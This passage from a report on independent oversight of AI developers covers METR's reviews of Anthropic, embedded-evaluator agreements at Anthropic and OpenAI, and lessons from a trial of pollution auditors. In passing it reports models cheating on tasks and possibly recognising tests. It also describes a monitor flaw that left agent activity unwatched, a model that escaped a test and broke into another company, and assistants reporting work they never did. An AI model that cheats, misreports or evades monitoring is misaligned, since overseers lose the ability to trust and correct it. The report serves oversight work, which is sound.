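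In another answer, Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments on covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

METR found one of the weakest parts of the argument by comparing two of Anthropic's documents. Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6's ability to do research mainly from a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But Anthropic's technical account of the model showed that three of them had originally called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR did not know how the follow-up had worked and suspected that being singled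 out might have put pressure on them.

The team then assessed whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the five redactions were right, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the reason given for the fifth should have included the company's own security as well as public safety. It considered all five redactions reasonable, but thought that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. This kind of review requires the unredacted text, which readers of the public version do not have, but it does not require access to the model.

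METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but not with all of its reasoning. It was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests, because the model might have recognised those tests as artificial. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the tests had missed. In its own measurements, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. It recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all activity by the coding agents its staff use, up from 10 per cent.

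METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The review therefore came too late to inform the release decision, and it relied partly on evidence from public use.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions but recommends reading the first, because it assesses the report as METR originally received it (METR, 2026). Before publication, Anthropic had METR reword one minor point that revealed too much about changes in training. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, but it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

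### What a reader of documents has to take on trust

A reviewer of this kind can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but often not whether the evidence is accurate. METR faced this limit in its first such review, of a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the attempts to overcome it.

Anthropic filled in an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had completed. One assumption on the checklist was that training had not penalised the model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the model merely to hide those intentions. Anthropic first answered that any pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

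Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead METR. The company was mistaken about its own training, and an outsider discovered the mistake by asking a follow-up question. This is strong evidence for letting reviewers ask questions as well as read documents. It also shows how easily a wrong answer can go unnoticed, because METR could not have corrected this one from the documents alone.

METR wanted to compare the checklist with what employees believed, so it asked to interview people who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single employee cannot confirm much about a company's training methods. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into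 the newer model.

Document reviews can still reach unwelcome conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and the review cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Anthropic is unlikely to have been using its veto to suppress criticism, since it let this review through.

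The terms changed during the autumn. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later. It covers another part of the same document and draws on extensive further non-public data. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning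 threshold by then. The two teams studied different risks, so comparing their reviews can't show how much the extra data contributed.

Anthropic had by then begun to move beyond document reviews. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access, which would let the team check more of the facts itself.

### Testing without the company's permission

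Anyone with an account can test a released model and publish the results without the company's approval. OpenAI confirmed to the Future of Life Institute that even its contracted evaluators may publish freely about tests they run on the public version. But people testing the public version have only black-box access to the finished product, and they can't start until it is released.

Outside researchers' work can also break the company's rules. Terms of service commonly forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, but researchers have to try this to test whether the safeguards work. The company's automated systems may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator would produce close copies of scenes from films. Researchers also worry about American laws against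 computer hacking and bypassing copyright protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the main hacking law for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a study of racial bias may not count as security research.

Companies offer outsiders two official routes to access. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give free use of their models to researchers the companies select. Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting faults of a specified kind, and work well for faults the company already wants to hear about. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method of defeating GPT-5's safeguards on biology, but applicants needed the company's approval and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google's bounty for AI products, launched the same year, paid for security flaws and excluded prompts that merely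 get a model to say something forbidden.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith and within stated rules, and they want companies to make two such promises:

- The legal promise is not to sue. It would cover researchers who follow the usual rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, such as reporting a dangerous flaw to the company before publishing it.
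- The technical promise is not to suspend researchers' accounts for their tests. Companies could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, approve researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers an appeal that somebody independent reviews.

The second promise, not to suspend researchers' accounts, matters more from day to day, because a company can suspend an account in seconds, while a lawsuit is expensive for everyone. It is also harder to keep, because people who want to misuse a model will say they are researchers, and a company that waits to find out may let harm continue. Approving researchers in advance keeps out most impostors but tends to favour people at well-known institutions, so Longpre and colleagues also want a way to appeal.

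More than 350 researchers and other experts signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour, although it would give them no more access than customers have.

A researcher who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell. In 2023 a group including researchers at Google found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Software companies have followed similar customs for decades, but these don't suit AI flaws as well. An AI flaw may appear in only some conversations, it may involve discrimination rather than security, and a trick that works on one company's model often works on its rivals' models too.

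*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for handling such reports. Researchers would use a standard form that records the version of the model, how to reproduce the flaw and whom it might harm. Companies would accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect the people who send them. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose models might share the flaw. The centre is the most ambitious part of the proposal, because somebody has to pay for it and competitors have to trust it with details of unrepaired flaws.

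Companies have adopted parts of both proposals. OpenAI widened its legal promise to cover academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the first paper. Anthropic and Meta also promised not to sue some good-faith researchers, but reserved the right to decide who qualified. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. These steps deal mainly with lawsuits. None lets a researcher whose account has been suspended appeal to anyone outside the company, or creates the shared centre for reporting flaws.

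## Evaluators working inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Apollo Research describes embedded evaluators as the first step in the slowdown that company leaders called for that month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his promise around the time of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". GovAI quotes him as "unilaterally committing" Anthropic to the idea, so he did not make it conditional on what rivals did. He also promised an ongoing arrangement, whereas earlier visits by evaluators had lasted days or weeks.

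Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Outsiders can check that promise by asking whether evaluators see what comparable employees see. GovAI says evaluators should be compared with staff who assess similar risks, or with senior researchers on alignment. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also spoke in favour of embedded evaluators, but GovAI counts their statements as general support, not commitments.

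The White House Accord on Super Intelligence requires less than Altman promised. According to Anthropic, which signed it, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Under that wording, a company could comply by paying a firm to query its models over the internet. In November, OpenAI announced its first agreements with embedded evaluators. It presented them as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly fulfil the Accord, but worries that OpenAI was backing away from that promise.

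GovAI lists only two embedded assessments before the pledges, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in July and August. It lists none at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or xAI, and it is unclear whether any of these four had let evaluators in by early December. Google DeepMind's safety framework says that it uses external evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. GovAI also notes that, in August, NPR reported that one of Meta's models had reached the internet through a badly configured test and broken into another company's systems. Embedded evaluators might help prevent this kind of accident.

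### What evaluators gain by working on site

The March assessment shows why an evaluator might want to work inside the company. METR was testing the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which has to identify which activity comes from those agents. METR found that changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read from the computer they run on) made the system misclassify the agents' activity, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone testing the model from outside could not have found the flaw, because it was in the monitoring system.

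Evaluators on site can examine a company's actual internal set-up. If the company instead built a copy for outsiders to test remotely, they could not easily tell whether it was accurate, and GovAI points out that the copy would need constant updating as the company gave its models new tools and permissions. Evaluators on site can also ask for more evidence when the first batch is poor, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI in the summer when they requested a fuller set of transcripts.

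Evaluators already inside a company can also start investigating at once when something goes wrong, instead of after weeks of negotiation. They know the systems, have signed the legal agreements and have set up their accounts.

Evaluators on site also learn things by accident, which worries companies. They may overhear a conversation about the next model, and employees may tell them about concerns never raised with a manager. GovAI suggests that companies supervise evaluators, log what they open and keep them physically apart from teams whose work is unrelated to the assessment. These are reasonable ways to protect secrets, but they also make evaluators less likely to stumble on problems that nobody thought to include in the scope. The chance of finding such problems is a large part of the case for having evaluators on site.

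### The agreements of October and November

Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment under an agreement that Anthropic announced on 15 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Under its main terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed beforehand (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026).

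In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements in enough detail to compare them with Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with Transluce |
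|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has reviewed and approved |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Materials | Roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
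| Talks with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Researchers provide context, but Apollo cannot freely publish what they say | OpenAI offers its assessors discussions with the researchers responsible, as each assessment needs |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
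| Comment on the limits | METR may describe the redactions and say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how the limits affect its conclusions | Transluce may list refused requests and say whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The biggest difference is the access evaluators start with. METR's team at Anthropic starts with roughly the access a colleague would have, and Anthropic must justify removing anything from a report. OpenAI's evaluators start with a selection of material. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

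METR's own work at OpenAI falls in between, as an open-ended audit of a single training run. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.) METR may test checkpoints from that run, read records of the model's attempts at its tasks and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. The companies' own testers and monitors have already examined the same material, so METR will also be able to report what they missed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was only preliminarily agreed.

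Goodfire's researchers will examine models' internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so the agreement hardly belongs in the comparison. Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent check on the company.

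### From discovery to publication at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report from its access to Anthropic. The work had begun on 12 August, before the pledges. The report states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one Anthropic announced in October. METR could comment on the redactions, as it could in the review of Anthropic's risk report that it published the same day.

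METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

Anthropic narrowed the inquiry once, by dropping a check midway through. METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. It had not yet reached any conclusion, so nobody outside the company can say what METR would have found. Dropping a check leaves outsiders with less than a redaction does, because an evaluator who has seen the redacted evidence can still say whether it matters.

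Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR nonetheless got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records and on what staff told it. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

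Brinsa describes one finding that came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public report could not have made this criticism of Anthropic's wording, because it relied on the private text, but Anthropic let METR publish it.

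The main estimate fared worse. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The public part of the evidence uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, that score was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analysis choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

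So the public evidence is compatible with almost no acceleration and with nearly a tripling. METR narrowed this range partly with evidence that the public cannot see. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what the redacted evidence shows.

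Anthropic said that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The argument has some merit, since Amodei wants the industry to slow down and publishing ways to speed up research would have the opposite effect. But it applies to nearly everything worth knowing about whether AI research is speeding up. If that evidence is always considered too useful to publish, outsiders will see only the conclusions drawn from it.

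The October terms might have produced a fuller report. An estimate of algorithmic progress is not customer data or legally privileged material, and not obviously a description of a model's architecture. But these are only examples of the categories Anthropic and METR agreed on, and another category could cover the estimate. METR's next reports under those terms will show how narrow the categories are in practice. METR has also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access, so readers have reason to look closely at how freely it uses its right to comment.

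### From discovery to publication at OpenAI

OpenAI's pilots had produced no comparable report by early December, so we have to work out from the terms how a finding would be handled. Suppose Transluce discovers a gap in one of OpenAI's tests for deception. The test counts false answers to factual questions but misses cases where a model reports work it never did, as Larch's assistant does. Under Transluce's agreement, the finding would have to pass through the following stages.

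1. OpenAI approves the people who will do the work. It may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
2. OpenAI selects the models and the tests. If the faulty test is not in the selection, Transluce never sees it.
3. Transluce notices something odd in the transcripts and asks for more. OpenAI may refuse, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI turned down.
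4. Transluce checks which models are affected. If the false reports appear only in a model that OpenAI uses internally, Transluce cannot publish the result. It has to find the same behaviour in a released model.
5. OpenAI reads the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. That could include the test itself, since the test is not public.
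6. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It can also go to the committee directly.
7. Transluce publishes what remains and says whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The committee gets the complete version.

The fourth stage is the most worrying. Under these terms, evaluators could study a model like the internal one behind the Hugging Face break-in and find the same tendency, and the public would not read about it. The committee would, which has some value because its members can question OpenAI's managers. But the committee is part of OpenAI, and the published terms don't require it to tell anyone else.

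Apollo's agreement has a different weak point, which is that it limits when Apollo can publish what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that she warned her managers about the false reports in March. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

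This rule has some merit, because people misremember and a report that repeats office gossip would deserve little trust. Auditors should want meeting minutes as well as engineers' accounts. But an ignored warning may have left no written record, in which case the company decides whether the public hears about it. After OpenAI dismissed safety staff in October, employees may also hesitate to say anything their employer will be asked to confirm.

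Apollo Research considers the right to explain its conditions and limits publicly an essential part of the agreement, and calls it "meta-transparency". All three agreements in the table include this right in some form. Companies give up very little by granting it, and it would have prevented some past confusion, such as when people mistook METR's early tests for audits. But readers learn only that something is missing. An evaluator who writes that redactions affected its conclusions usually cannot say in which direction.

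### Apollo's complaint

Apollo used that right within weeks. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

The November announcements do describe something larger. Apollo's team was to look at training, evaluations and internal deployment. For the first stage alone, OpenAI offered selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, records of how its staff had intervened in training, and the behaviour its monitors had flagged. But because the text says only "selected", OpenAI could choose one model and one stretch of its training, give Apollo far less than it expected, and still say it had kept to the text. The agreement would have left less room for dispute if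 it had named the models or stated how many there would be.

Meinke's complaint matters most for what Apollo set out to test in its pilot, which covers all four of its claims about subversion. Records from part of one model's training could show whether that part rewarded subversion, but they would provide almost no evidence of what OpenAI's other models had done inside the company. Researchers at the group Nightingale, quoted by EconoTimes, also think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

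Even without this dispute, few people outside OpenAI seem to think the pilots amount to employee-like access. Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz criticizes the pilots but is glad they are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to host them and it chose credible partners.

OpenAI's best defence is that these are first attempts. Six weeks is short, but long enough to find out whether the accounts work and whether lawyers will delay every transcript. Transluce says that it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. If the second agreement has similar limits, it will be hard to keep describing them as early problems.

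### What a better agreement would contain

GovAI published its design for embedded assessments on 21 September, after the pledges and before the first agreements. It breaks the design into seven questions and recommends an answer to each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
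| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, on a par with comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they look? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after particular events, or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents and major changes |
| What are the terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | The two sides settle them in advance |
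| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or a government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and in time a government |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to this on access and length of stay. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has the clearer route for serious problems. It falls short mainly because of who must justify a refusal. GovAI wants developers to grant evaluators' requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluators that reason. A company can still refuse under that rule, but the evaluator can publish the reason if it is a bad one.

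GovAI also asks the company to make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the evaluators' recommendations, and to publish a report, with regular updates, stating which ones it will adopt and how. Without this, evaluators could keep finding the same flaw every quarter without the company fixing it.

GovAI is less strict elsewhere. As one way to reassure nervous companies, it mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. A company would be most tempted to use such a clause when the findings were worst. Anthropic has already given up the power to block METR's reports, so there is no need to offer it to other companies. GovAI's underlying worry is fair, though. As long as assessments are voluntary, companies that agree to them take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid.

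The quarrel with OpenAI shows why it helps to test a developer's safety claims one by one, as evaluators do in Apollo's design. If evaluators see only one training run, their report has to mark the other claims as untested, so readers can see that access was narrowed and count the untested claims.

The design also shows how much access some claims require. Apollo's third claim is that no model ever attempted subversion during internal deployment. A single transcript of an attempt would disprove this, but a narrow pilot could not prove it, because the claim covers every model the company uses internally. Even a large number of clean transcripts from one model would not be enough. OpenAI therefore also has a reason to widen Apollo's access, if it wants the pilot to show more than that Apollo found no attempts in the material it saw.

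Apollo Research calls its principles a minimal starting point, and warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. When Anthropic announced its agreement, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Tests done on site are particularly hard to repeat, because another team cannot easily rerun an experiment on an internal model with a private monitoring system that has since changed. Admitting two organisations to examine the same training run would help, and would be less work for the developer than admitting two to examine different ones, because its staff would only have to prepare the material once.

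### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks, as Сизов reports. The daily work is probably similar, because in both cases outsiders sit in the building, get to know the staff and see changes as they happen.

The comparison with bank examiners starts to fail when a company refuses to cooperate. A US statute, which GovAI lists among its precedents, lets federal examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. METR has no such power. Anthropic changed its mind halfway through METR's inquiry into how the company divides its computing power and dropped the inquiry, which a bank could not do to an examiner. METR could only report that this had happened.

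Some of OpenAI's conditions resemble the rules for inspections that have legal force. The European Central Bank sets the scope and timetable of an on-site inspection in advance. International nuclear inspectors may visit only agreed points within declared facilities, and the country concerned must consent to each inspector by name, partly to protect industrial secrets. So asking for an agreed scope and a say over personnel does not prove that a company is acting in bad faith. But a bank cannot narrow an inspection by reinterpreting what the inspectors came to see, as Apollo says OpenAI has done.

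Banking also has firmer rules about examiners taking jobs with the banks they examine. Certain senior American examiners may not take paid work from a bank for a year after examining it. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one member of the team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, and received and declined an offer. Bot Mutiny notes that METR disclosed this and had a colleague who didn't have the conflict review that person's work. Few people have the skills for this work and AI companies want to hire most of them, so such conflicts will come up again. GovAI suggests waiting periods for evaluators too, although its main concern is that they might carry secrets to a competitor.

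METR, Apollo and Transluce all intend to publish, which is an advantage over bank regulators, who generally keep their examination reports confidential. But a bank regulator can order the bank to change what it does, whereas an embedded evaluator who finds a serious problem can only persuade the company or tell the public. Redaction therefore does more damage in AI than in banking, because it weakens the evaluators' only means of pressure.

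## Who selects and pays the auditors

An evaluator with the right to publish criticism may still withhold it if the company chose it, pays it, can end its access or might one day hire its staff. Nobody has measured how much this distorts AI audits. The best causal evidence comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial there with the state's environmental regulator, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

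### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing a false report could lose its certificate.

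Factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

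- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the factory had no say over the fee.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
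- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. In 29 per cent of audits there, the auditors had reported a reading as within the legal limit when it was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80 per cent.

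On average, auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The new system raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing 50 to 70 per cent of that gap.

A survey about six months after the last audit visits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new system. The dirtiest factories had made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for large breaches.

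Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more truthfully at factories that neither chose nor paid them than at factories that did. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The trial tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, and a simple inequality shows why. An auditor who cares only about money gains by softening a bad report if

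d × V > q × L

where d is how much an honest report would reduce the auditor's chance of being rehired, V is the value of the future work, q is the chance that someone catches the softened report, and L is what the auditor loses if that happens.

Suppose Larch's auditor expects $10 million of future work from Larch, and a critical report would cut its chance of getting that work by 50 percentage points. Honesty would then cost it $5 million on average. If being caught softening the report would cost it $20 million, a 5 per cent chance of detection makes the expected cost of softening only $1 million. Raising that chance to 20 per cent brings the expected cost to $4 million, so softening still pays. But if somebody other than Larch chooses the next auditor, a critical report no longer reduces the auditor's chance of future work, and even a small chance of detection is enough to deter it from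 softening the report. These figures are invented, but Duflo and colleagues make the same point about back-checks, which they think give only weak incentives while a reputation for leniency still wins business.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, and AI differs from pollution in several ways that matter here.

A back-check, in which a second team repeats an auditor's measurement, works only when competent teams should get similar results. Two engineers who sample the same drain a few days apart should get similar numbers. But METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating, so a different figure from a second team would not have shown that METR was dishonest, or even wrong.

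Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. More than 30 audit firms worked in the trial each year, and the places under the new system were oversubscribed. By contrast, only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. They also have few developers to examine, so an evaluator that offends a company will probably need its cooperation again within a year.

Gujarat's factories also had to submit audits and faced a regulator that could punish them, though about three in ten submitted none in a given year. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually decline an audit if it dislikes the evaluator it is assigned.

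The trial's main lesson still applies despite these differences. People who assess a client are influenced by who hires them, and certificates and rotation rules did not prevent that in Gujarat. AI evaluators often stand to lose access rather than a fee, but the inequality covers access too. A non-profit that takes no money from a developer still has a V, because it can't do its work without the developer's models.

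A smaller problem in the Gujarat trial was that auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its pollution controls for the day. An AI model can similarly behave better when it detects a test. Unannounced back-checks avoided the problem in Gujarat, and the equivalent for an AI auditor is probably to read logs of real use.

### Who funds AI evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping from 2026, covers every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. It traces each evaluation to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders. The developers did 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves. Other organisations did the remaining 166 or so, a little over two per card.

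The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. A small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provide much of the funding, which is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

The mapping can include only what evaluators and funders disclose, and developers decide which evaluations to cite in a system card. Counting evaluations gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as months of work. Concentrated funding doesn't show that anyone's findings are biased, but several evaluators could be harmed at once if one large donor lost interest or developed a conflict of interest.

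The funding models now in use leave evaluators dependent on companies in different ways.

| Evaluator | Where the money comes from | How it still depends on a company |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | Access to models and staff, and free use of models |
| Transluce, in its pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI does not pay for the pilot | OpenAI chooses the material and has not yet settled the terms of a larger assessment planned for 2027 |
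| Epoch AI | Donations and paid projects | Some of the paying clients are developers whose models it tests |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture | Fees, access and a large existing business relationship |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | An arrangement that resembles contract work | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

METR's donors include large American foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

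Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has both kinds of income. Its *support us* page lists work for OpenAI on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and model evaluations for Google DeepMind. OpenAI's models are among those tested on FrontierMath, so readers of the scores have reason to ask what OpenAI was able to see. They can ask this because Epoch publishes its client list, although it may leave out projects worth less than $30,000.

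Goodfire's arrangement raises few worries about conflict, as long as nobody later calls the result an independent audit.

### Accenture and Anthropic

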